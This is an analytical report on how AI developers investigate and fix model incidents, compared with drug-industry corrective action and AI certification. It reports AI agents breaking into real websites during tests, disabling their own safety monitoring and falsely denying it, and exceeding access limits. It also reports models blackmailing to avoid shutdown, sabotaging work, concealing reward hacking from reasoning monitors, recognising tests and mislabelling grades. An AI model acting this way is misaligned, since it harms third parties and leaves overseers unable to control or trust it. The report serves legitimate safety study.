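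In July, Anthropic suggested that its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained what was in and out of scope. Clear instructions seem to be a good fix for Opus 4.7 but an inadequate one for Mythos 5, which still did severe harm in most runs of the simulated task even though the task stated a scope.

Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents through its monitors. The new live monitor caught the behaviour reliably, but this was an easy test because Anthropic had built it after discovering these incidents. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, this monitor flagged about half of the actions.

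The monitor had the same weakness as Anthropic's first explanation, since both relied on the model's own account of what it was doing. An effectiveness check should find problems like this before another failure reveals them. Anthropic says it is making the monitor more robust and is meanwhile running a second monitor for incidents of this kind.

### More cases in October

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more unauthorised actions by Claude, in other evaluations and in its staff's use of the model. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around data access restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal and the cases as much less severe than the earlier intrusions.

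*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. This considerably extended its August requirement, which isolated only cyber evaluations by default. An evaluation with no connection can't submit a web form. But some of the cases came from internal use, which the suspension doesn't cover and where Anthropic still depends on the model's behaviour and on monitors.

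In September the company wrote that the worst behaviours were unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The October cases were milder, so they don't refute this, but they show that Claude sometimes ignored limits outside hacking exercises too.

### OpenAI's incidents

OpenAI's sequence began with the Hugging Face break-in. The models had escaped through a previously unknown software vulnerability, so the first public explanation was a flaw in containment. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and a technical report, but had given no date for the report. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing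 resources for cyber defence and for the details of the attack. The computing resources could help potential victims, but the details would be more useful for corrective action because outsiders could use them to test OpenAI's explanation.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. If so, repairing the vulnerability is like replacing the gasket. The repair closes the route the agents used, but agents with the same motive could look for another.

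On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed a second case. Irregular had found that OpenAI models that had internet access by mistake had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that the case closely resembles Anthropic's. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests with internet access.

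The fault was therefore partly in a supplier's product, as with CareFusion's sealing material, and at least two developers used that product. Anthropic's rules for partners should reduce the risk in tests of Anthropic's models, but they don't apply to Irregular when it tests another developer's models. So either OpenAI has to make its own arrangements or Irregular has to change its environments for every client.

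In September, OpenAI adopted a disclosure framework with deadlines. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Deadlines get information to outsiders sooner, and other developers can then search their own records, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's July announcement. But deadlines don't press a company to find the right cause, because it could meet every one by describing events it doesn't understand.

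On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the cases could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Giving no cause is better than inventing one, but these cases are worrying because monitoring is one of the main remedies for all the other incidents. A drug plant would have a comparable problem if a fault in its filling line also switched off the air sampler. Without knowing the cause, OpenAI can still protect the monitoring, for example by denying agents permission to change it, but it can't yet say which change to the model would make them stop trying.

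### Which cases came after a fix

Many of these incidents happened before the repairs were made, though a run of news reports can make it look as if the repairs failed. Incidents are often announced months after they happen, so the date of the event is needed to tell which ones came after a repair.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer or tester disclosed it | Did it follow a relevant fix? |
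|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude intrusions from Irregular's environment | From April 2026 | 30 July | No |
| Intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 9 September | No |
| AISI's cyber test | Before August 2026 | 4 August | No |
| Most of OpenAI's 19 cases | May or June 2026 | By 16 October | No, they preceded the July disclosure |
| OpenAI agents weakening monitoring | Shortly before disclosure | 20 October | Possibly |

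The Opus 4.6 case showed a failure in how Anthropic searched for incidents, not in how it fixed them. Anthropic's quick review in July relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set in which the model had internet access. After discovering the omission, Anthropic did a thorough search in September. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review, and found no further cases as severe as the four it already knew about. FDA rules likewise require drug makers to extend an investigation to other batches that could have the same problem.

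One of the October forms also seems to predate the August fixes. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

The OpenAI monitoring cases are the best candidates for recurrence, but they are ambiguous. If the fault is that agents persist with a task beyond what anyone authorised, it remained after whatever OpenAI changed over the summer. If the agents simply misread their instructions, the fault was new. As with the foreign-material complaints at Hikal, nobody can tell whether a fault has returned without knowing what it was.

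None of the cases clearly shows a fault returning after a developer had identified its cause and fixed it. This is only weak evidence that the fixes worked, because only a few months had passed and some of the fixes prevent a model from doing harm without changing the model itself. A model in a sealed environment can't attack a real company, however reckless it is. A year without intrusions would therefore be good evidence that Anthropic's environments are sealed, but almost no evidence of whether its models are any less reckless.

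### What company reports can show

Broader collections of incidents don't fill this gap. Popchanovska and colleagues (2026) classified the responses to 9,705 media-reported incident entries, far more than any company has published, but did not test whether the responses worked. Journalists usually write about an incident while it is news, when the developer may have announced a response but has had little time to check whether it worked. Such a collection can therefore show what organisations do after an incident, but the most common responses are not necessarily the most effective.

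The companies' own reports are much more detailed, but each company chooses what to search and what to publish. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents in a year. One reviews nearly all its transcripts and finds 16 of them, while the other reviews a small sample and finds 2. If both publish everything they find, the more careful developer will appear to have eight times as many incidents. A third developer that never looks will appear to have none. Regulators and customers therefore can't use counts of published incidents to rank developers by safety, and penalising the developer with the longest list would discourage the others from searching.

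Rates are more informative, but only when they come from similar conditions. Anthropic's July review found 6 harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found 9 among 43 runs with Mythos 5. Most of the difference must come from the test conditions, since AISI gave the model the internet access that Anthropic thought its own tests lacked. Neither rate measures how likely Claude is to do something similar for a paying customer.

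Company reports are most believable when they include something the company would have preferred not to find. Anthropic had little to gain from writing that its first account was too generous to its models, that its monitor would have missed the worst incident, or that it had probably made a mistake in training Mythos 5. These admissions are good evidence that a plausible first explanation can be incomplete, and so can a fix. Claims that newer models are better deserve more caution, because the company making them also designed the test, chose the scenarios and decided when to publish.

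An outside investigator can reduce that problem by choosing which records to read. Anthropic's agreement with METR lasts eight weeks, and the two can extend it. It lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement was useful even before the investigation began. While assembling files for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its July search had missed.

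Anthropic now runs the simulated capture-the-flag task as a standard test before each release. If it keeps the task unchanged and publishes the result for every model, including any that do worse than the last, outsiders can see whether the rate of harmful actions keeps falling from about 30%.

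## Experiments on correcting a model's behaviour

Developers usually have to retrain a model to make the model itself less likely to do harm, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published work on how well retraining works. This evidence can be much cleaner than any from a drug plant, because a developer can copy a model, train the copies differently and test each in the same situation hundreds of times.

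### What can cause a model's behaviour

Developers usually build a language model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses. Reinforcement learning comes last. Whoever uses the model then adds instructions, and often software that lets it act.

A fault can start at any of these points, or with a decision someone made about them. The insurer in the earlier example, whose AI agent deleted a customer's file, might find a cause at every level.

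| Level | Possible cause of the deletion | Change that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples in which agents tidied folders by deleting old files | Examples in which agents ask first |
| Reward signal | Rewards for clearing a backlog, whatever the agent deleted | A penalty for deletions nobody asked for |
| Instructions | "Remove duplicate claims", with no definition of a duplicate | A definition, and a rule that a person approves each removal |
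| Surrounding software | An account with permission to delete files | An account without it |
| Organisation's decisions | A launch with no trial on copied files | A compulsory trial before any launch |

Any of these changes might have saved the file, so each cause could be called a root cause. But the changes would prevent different future incidents. Without the permission, the agent could not delete another file, but it could still overwrite one. Better training might prevent both, and would also help the developer's other customers.

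The insurer can't change the rewards and the developer can't see the insurer's permissions, so each will tend to stop at a cause within its reach. A joint investigation would be more likely to find the cause that matters most.

### Tracing a verbal habit to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually complete account of a developer tracing a fault, though the fault was harmless. Its GPT-5 models had started using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI noticed this but didn't find it alarming.

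Goblin mentions increased with GPT-5.4, and staff looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

The personality's instructions called for playful language, which could have explained some of this. To see whether training was also responsible, staff compared responses the model had produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others from the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for responses that mentioned the creatures.

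The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread because the reward made goblins more common in the model's responses, developers reused some of those responses as fine-tuning examples, and the model learned the habit again from the examples.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress mentions of goblins.

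Retiring the personality immediately reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4, so an effectiveness check on that model alone would have passed. The Codex instruction is a correction, because it tells the model not to mention goblins but leaves the tendency in place. Removing the reward is the corrective action. Checking whether it worked requires counting mentions of goblins in a model trained without that reward from the start and given no instruction to avoid them, and OpenAI's post gives no such count.

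The evidence for the cause is good, but it comes from observing a model that OpenAI had already trained. Training two copies, one with the reward and one without, would have given stronger evidence, though the goblin problem may not have justified the effort.

### When deleting the suspect examples changes nothing

Filtering may have been the weakest part of OpenAI's fix. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes experiments in which deleting the training examples most closely tied to a fault left the fault in place. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning.)

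The researchers studied three odd traits of Gemini models: doubting that the year was 2026, resorting to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told they were wrong. They fine-tuned a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, using 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo, an open model. The fine-tuned model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when the example responses to those prompts came from another Gemini model, but mostly didn't when they came from other developers' models. The prompts were the same each time, so those two traits must have come from the responses. Negative emotion depended much less on which model wrote the responses, and the researchers did not pursue it further.

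To find the source of the doubts about the date, the researchers then picked out the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked out the 540 where a response involved role-play. Replacing only those Gemini responses with another model's removed the trait in both cases. Deleting the same prompts and responses instead had almost no effect.

The usual definition of a root cause fits this result poorly, because removing the suspect examples did not prevent recurrence but replacing them did. Google DeepMind's interpretation is that related behaviour elsewhere in the data takes the place of the removed examples. In the insurer's case, deleting every example of an agent erasing files might do little if the remaining examples still show agents acting without asking. The developer would need to add examples of agents that ask.

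The experiments also show how a new model can inherit a fault by learning from an older model's responses, much as the goblins spread. A companion post, Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, compares finished Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Their scores on safety-related tests were very similar, so reinforcement learning had apparently added little. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models, and OpenAI's goblins began with a reward in reinforcement learning. Investigators therefore can't assume that a fault comes from any particular stage of training.

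### Passing the test that exposed the fault

A developer can train a model on only a limited set of situations and has to hope that what it learns carries over to others. If the training situations closely resemble the test that exposed a fault, the model may learn little more than how to behave in that kind of test. Its test score then improves even if the fault remains, and the developer loses the best means of detecting it.

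Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to correct a model's behaviour at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In earlier tests, models acting as agents in fictional companies had sometimes done serious harm to protect themselves or their goals. In one scenario, some models, including Claude 4 models, blackmailed an engineer after learning that he was about to shut them down and was having an affair.

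The researchers considered three possible causes. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, its training in skills such as coding might have had a bad side effect, or its safety training might have had a gap. They settled mainly on the gap. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations, with no examples of an agent using tools such as email. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

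They also argue that the other two explanations are wrong because the models' behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reinforcement learning in that experiment used only tasks aimed at harmlessness. It couldn't show whether training in coding or other skills had caused the problem.

To compare remedies, the researchers gave copies of Sonnet 4 different extra training and measured how often each copy did harm in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4's pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so its pretraining data could not have included descriptions of that test. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

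| Extra training | Amount | Harmful behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI in similar scenarios declines to do harm | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

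Training a model on about 10,000 examples of the right action, in scenarios much like those in the test, removed only a third of the harmful behaviour. Adding reasons for the action to the examples worked far better. Training on examples of an AI giving advice matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much data, although the AI in those examples had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own.

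The advice training also generalised better. In Anthropic's separate automated assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did best of those compared, while training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour. This result matters more than the scores in the table. The researchers used the three scenarios to choose between many versions of their training data, so the scores on those scenarios probably overstate how well the chosen version works.

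The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%, barely below that of the untreated model. A corrective action record that read only "trained the model on ethical dilemmas" would describe both the version that worked and the one that failed.

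Anthropic also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

Sonnet 4.5's good scores may have had another cause. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says the model scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised when it was being tested and behaved much better then. A model could therefore get the same passing score by learning the right behaviour for one kind of scenario or by learning to recognise tests.

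### How far better training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. A large set of these texts, which were not about blackmail, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that traits taught to Gemini 3 Flash with related methods held up outside the training situations. This makes it less likely that the results depend on some peculiarity of Claude, though teaching a new trait may be easier than removing an old fault.

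Anthropic applied its new techniques to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards. Later models, including Opus 4.7, still broke into real companies' systems. The techniques could have made such incidents rarer without preventing them. Kutasov and colleagues had also warned that the techniques would not stop a model learning bad habits from badly designed rewards. Still, a customer would have been wrong to infer from Opus 4.5's 0% blackmail score that its successors would behave well in a hacking test.

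By December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, sounded less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the judgment of a team that had spent months investigating incidents, not the result of a new experiment. It doesn't contradict the May results, since training on advice can generalise better than training on the test and still not generalise far enough.

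New searches for faults support the more pessimistic view. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) noted the progress on the original blackmail tests, then looked for other failures in simulated workplaces. They found models from several developers altering records to hide a founder's suspicious payment to himself, and Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaging an experiment it objected to. Rerunning only the old tests would not have revealed these failures. However, they searched deliberately for bad cases, so their rates don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

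### A penalty on what the model wrote

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Developers may be tempted to fix a fault by penalising the model whenever it writes about committing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

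The shortcuts were reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

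| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The hacks the model did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have reported a 61% improvement.

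Google also did a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. It is less clear that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, because models often find more shortcuts as training goes on.

Nobody applied the penalty to the reasoning on purpose, so this was not a failed corrective action. But a developer under pressure to fix a fault quickly could easily do the same deliberately, and the fault would disappear from its records. A drug plant would get a similar result by rewarding analysts for reporting fewer contaminated samples. Google cites the episode as a reason it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

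Written reasoning may become less useful even without such a penalty. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

### Designing an effectiveness check for a model

A sound test of a fix requires the developer to write down, before any retraining, the fault, the suspected cause, how often the fault occurs and how far that rate must fall for the fix to count as a success. Otherwise, the developer can too easily look through many results afterwards and find one that improved.

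**Held-out situations.** The check should include the original incident, close variations on it, and situations that look different but should trigger the same fault if the suspected cause is right. If the insurer's developer blames training that rewarded acting without permission, it could test whether an agent in a payroll system changes a bank account without asking. The developer must not use this last group for training or for choosing between possible fixes. A situation that staff have used to pick the best of twenty training sets is no longer held out.

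The number of different situations tested matters as well as the number of runs. Suppose a model always misbehaves in one situation out of ten and never in the other nine. Testing one randomly chosen situation 500 times has a 90% chance of missing the fault, while testing 50 randomly chosen situations once each has a better than 99% chance of finding it.

An experiment needs enough runs to show whether a model's behaviour has improved. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times in the scenario about the founder's payment. Opus 4.7 tampered with records in 3 runs (95% confidence interval about 5% to 36%) and the newer Opus 4.8 in 1 (about 1% to 24%). With intervals this wide, the two models could easily have the same tampering rate. Even 20 runs without tampering would be compatible with a rate of about 15%, by the rule of three.

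The table shows how many runs of each model a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Rate before the fix | Rate after the fix | Runs needed of each model |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 3% | About 50 |
| 22% | 15% | About 480 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | About 23,500 |

The first two rows use the rates that Kutasov and colleagues measured. A developer can manage thousands of short runs, a great advantage over a plant that makes 100 batches a year. Long agent tasks cost more, and each run may need someone to check it.

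**Comparison with the uncorrected model.** A new set of situations may be easier than the old one, so the developer should test the uncorrected model on it too. The developer should also train a third copy on the same amount of unrelated material, because any further training can shift a model's behaviour. If the third copy improves as much as the corrected one, the content of the fix probably contributed little to the improvement.

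The comparison should also cover how often each model writes that it may be in a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sabotage scenario might be an evaluation. If a corrected model behaves better but also writes this much more often, the developer can't tell whether the fix worked. Realistic scenarios and transcripts from ordinary use help with this.

**Judging what the model did.** After Google's accident, it would be unwise to judge a fix by what the model writes in its reasoning. Logs of the files it changed and the messages it sent are better evidence. No one can read thousands of transcripts, so developers usually have another AI model grade them, but these graders have faults too.

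Lynch and colleagues asked AI graders to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time when told that developers would use the "non-compliant" label to train the behaviour away, and 17% of the time when told that they would use the opposite label to do so. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary transcripts.

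A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7%, but only about 18% of cases were labelled correctly. In 76% of cases it now returned no valid label, mostly because it refused to choose. A developer should avoid telling the grader how the results will be used, count missing labels as well as wrong ones, and have people check a random sample.

**Side effects.** The effects of training can spread too far or not far enough. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments by Jan Betley and others in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made models misbehave much more generally. The check should therefore cover behaviour that nobody meant to change, including whether the model has started refusing reasonable requests. If a test counted only file deletions, an agent that had stopped doing any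 work would pass.

The developer should run the check again whenever it changes the model, its instructions or its tools. Mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models fell in GPT-5.4 but rose again in GPT-5.5. Repeating the same corrective training on the next model is not enough. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents each had been trained on beforehand.

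## How far the drug-plant evidence carries over to AI

The case for applying the drug industry's experience to AI certificates has three premises:

1. A company can have a documented corrective action system, face inspections under law, and still leave the causes of its failures in place.
2. Certification auditors examine similar documents with weaker powers.
3. Causes in AI systems are at least as hard to find as causes in drug plants, and repairs are at least as hard to verify.

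If all three are true, a certificate alone is weak evidence that a developer has fixed the causes of its incidents.

How weak an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is as evidence that a developer reliably fixes causes depends mainly on how many developers could pass the audit without doing so. Suppose 95% of the developers that reliably fix causes could pass, along with 75% of those that don't. A customer who thought a developer had a 50% chance of being reliable should then raise that to only about 56% on seeing its certificate. If 20% of the unreliable developers could pass instead, the chance would rise to about 83%. Nobody has measured these percentages, so the argument has to rely on indirect evidence.

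### What the drug records can support

Warning letters can't show how often corrective action fails. But the first premise is only that causes can persist under a documented system, and a few well-described cases, such as K.C. Pharmaceuticals' repeated trouble with its smoke studies, are enough to establish that.

The objection does limit how far the evidence carries over to AI. FDA investigators cite poor investigations in roughly one drug inspection in ten. They surely miss some bad investigations at the other plants, but the data don't show that most documented systems fail, so we can't conclude from them that most certified AI developers leave the causes of incidents in place.

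Firms with no system probably also do worse. Certified workplaces in the OHSAS 18001 study cut their injuries by a fifth, and a developer with no procedure might never record an incident. A certificate can therefore be a good reason to prefer one supplier to another. But a customer whose files an agent has deleted wants to know whether the developer has fixed that fault, and an average advantage over uncertified firms is weak evidence that it has.

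The AI incidents of 2026 don't help with this comparison. Anthropic had held its certificate for about a year when an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems. OpenAI, whose compliance page lists no such certificate, had serious incidents too. Two companies are too few for a useful comparison, and Anthropic's certificate may not have covered the evaluations where its incidents began.

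### Whether auditors would miss more than inspectors

The FDA inspects drug plants but does not certify them, so its records are not direct evidence about certificates. The argument depends on the assumption that if investigators with legal powers miss causes, auditors without those powers will miss more. That is plausible, but auditors return every year, while an FDA investigator may not, and a manager may speak more openly to an auditor than to an official who can stop the plant's sales.

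Cases where private reviewers did the checking are more direct evidence. TÜV Rheinland's auditors missed the substituted gel at PIP, and auditors in Gujarat reported far more compliance than there was until researchers changed who paid them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

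The MAX is an extreme case because Boeing's own employees are less independent than an ISO certifier. Still, these examples support the second premise better than the comparison of legal powers does, because they show that reviewers who depend on a company can miss or excuse serious problems.

### What a certificate promises

Defenders of certification can reply that critics hold it to a standard it was never meant to meet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a certificate as confirming that there is a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. On this view, an auditor who certified a sound management system made no error, even if a model later fails.

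This is a good answer to anyone who treats the certificate as a safety rating. It is less convincing on corrective action, because clause 10.2 requires a company to determine the causes of a nonconformity and review whether its corrective action worked. A customer can reasonably expect the auditor to have looked for evidence that the company's fixes work.

One way to meet that expectation is to report two findings. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a method for AI that controls physical equipment, which keeps the auditor's decision on conformity unchanged and adds a separate diagnosis of the system's assurance. An auditor could then record that a developer's corrective action file meets the standard but that the tests behind it are weak.

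### Where AI repairs are easier to check

An AI developer can easily rerun a simulated incident thousands of times with both the old model and the new one, but a drug maker can't remake last year's contaminated batch with only a gasket changed.

A developer can also send one repair to every copy of a system. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, did this after its cars passed school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. Waymo said it had updated all affected vehicles by November 2025. But Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after that. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, is now examining whether the update was adequate and what caused the incidents.

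If a repair sent to every car at once is the wrong one, every car stays faulty. The timing doesn't prove that Waymo's repair was wrong, since a larger fleet would meet more school buses and officials may have been watching more closely. Waymo also says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, although schools close for the summer and a car can break the rule without getting a citation.

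The regulator had violations to investigate because people outside Waymo kept track of them. Schools in Austin recorded 19 and schools in Atlanta reported six. Few customers of a coding agent keep a comparable count of what it does wrong.

### Where AI repairs are harder to check

Developers replace models much faster than drug plants replace filling lines. A developer that releases a model every three months would release four between annual audits and twelve during the life of a certificate, which *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) says is typically three years. By the time an auditor read the effectiveness check, the model it described might no longer be in use. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

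Some models also behave better when they detect a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Staff at drug plants behave better in front of investigators too, but a laboratory can still test the drug itself, because being observed doesn't affect bacteria. An AI agent's product is its behaviour, so testers have nothing separate to test. They can make their scenarios more realistic or study ordinary use, but thousands of reruns are much less informative if the model recognises each one as a test.

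AI also lacks a mature inspectorate like the FDA's. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026, outside evaluators of frontier models depended on the companies' goodwill and rarely had more than a few weeks for an assessment. METR's eight-week agreement with Anthropic is better, but still voluntary.

Finally, there is little agreement on what to count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that definitions differ on whether a near miss is an incident. They also ask whether a failure that recurs should count as one incident or several. A database that merged the repeats into one entry would hide the evidence that a fix had failed. The European Commission's reporting template has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't specify whether that means the day the harm stopped or the day the developer fixed the system.

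Even with agreed definitions, developers would miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer that checked a repair with only its automated monitors could miss many failures its customers noticed.

The third premise is too strong as a general rule. An AI repair can be much easier to verify than a repair to a filling line when the fault appears reliably in a simulation. It can be harder when the fault is rare, depends on unusual circumstances or disappears in tests. But the weaker premise is enough for the conclusion. Clause 10.2 does not specify any particular reruns, so a developer with every technical advantage over a drug plant could still get its certificate with a signed form.

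### One incident under four kinds of assurance

Suppose a developer sells an agent that handles refunds for online shops. An employee has to approve any refund above $100. At one shop, the agent finds a manager's password in a shared folder, signs in as the manager and approves 60 large refunds.

The developer cancels the refunds and investigates. It decides that the agent's instructions didn't forbid using other people's accounts, so it adds a prohibition and trains the model on examples of agents asking for approval. It then simulates 300 large refunds. The agent never uses the password, and the developer closes the case.

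Those clean runs put the fault rate for refunds below about 1%, by the rule of three. But the developer has missed several things. The same agent orders stock, and it still borrows an employee's account in 4% of the orders that need approval. During training, the developer had rewarded it for closing requests, regardless of how it did so. Support staff had dismissed two earlier complaints as customer error, so the training team never heard about them.

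If the developer has only a certificate, the auditor may not include this case in the sample at the next audit. If the auditor does include it, the file would probably pass because it contains a cause, an action and a test report. The audit could still catch a developer that had promised the training and never done it. A good auditor might ask why every test involved a refund, but the rules would not let the auditor suggest a different cause.

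If the developer published its effectiveness checks along with a certificate, it would report the fault, its rate before and after the repair, the number of runs, the kinds of situation tested and the model version. A shop that uses the agent to manage stock could then see that nobody had tested it on orders. If the shop simulated 75 orders that needed approval, it would have about a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

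The shop would learn that the repair was incomplete but not why, because it couldn't see the reward used in training or the dismissed complaints. The developer might then train the agent on orders and publish a second clean result, leaving the fault in some third task. Published checks therefore work best when outsiders can choose some of the situations tested.

An independent outside team could read the support tickets, interview the trainers and repeat the incident, changing one suspected cause at a time. It would need the right records, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and the companies using their agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. If the developer had deleted the logs from the night of the refunds, the team might never learn how the agent found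 the password.

An inspector with legal powers could demand the sign-in records from all the shops and find cases that neither the shops nor the developer had noticed. The inspector could also run the agent and order the developer to withdraw it from stock ordering until the repair worked. The European Commission has comparable powers over the largest general-purpose models, though they might not extend to a small developer's shop agent. In the US, a bipartisan bill would create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

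Inspectors with legal powers won't necessarily diagnose the cause of an incident any better. An inspector with little experience of training models might accept the developer's explanation that the instructions were at fault, just as an inexperienced FDA investigator might accept retraining staff as the fix for a badly designed filling line.

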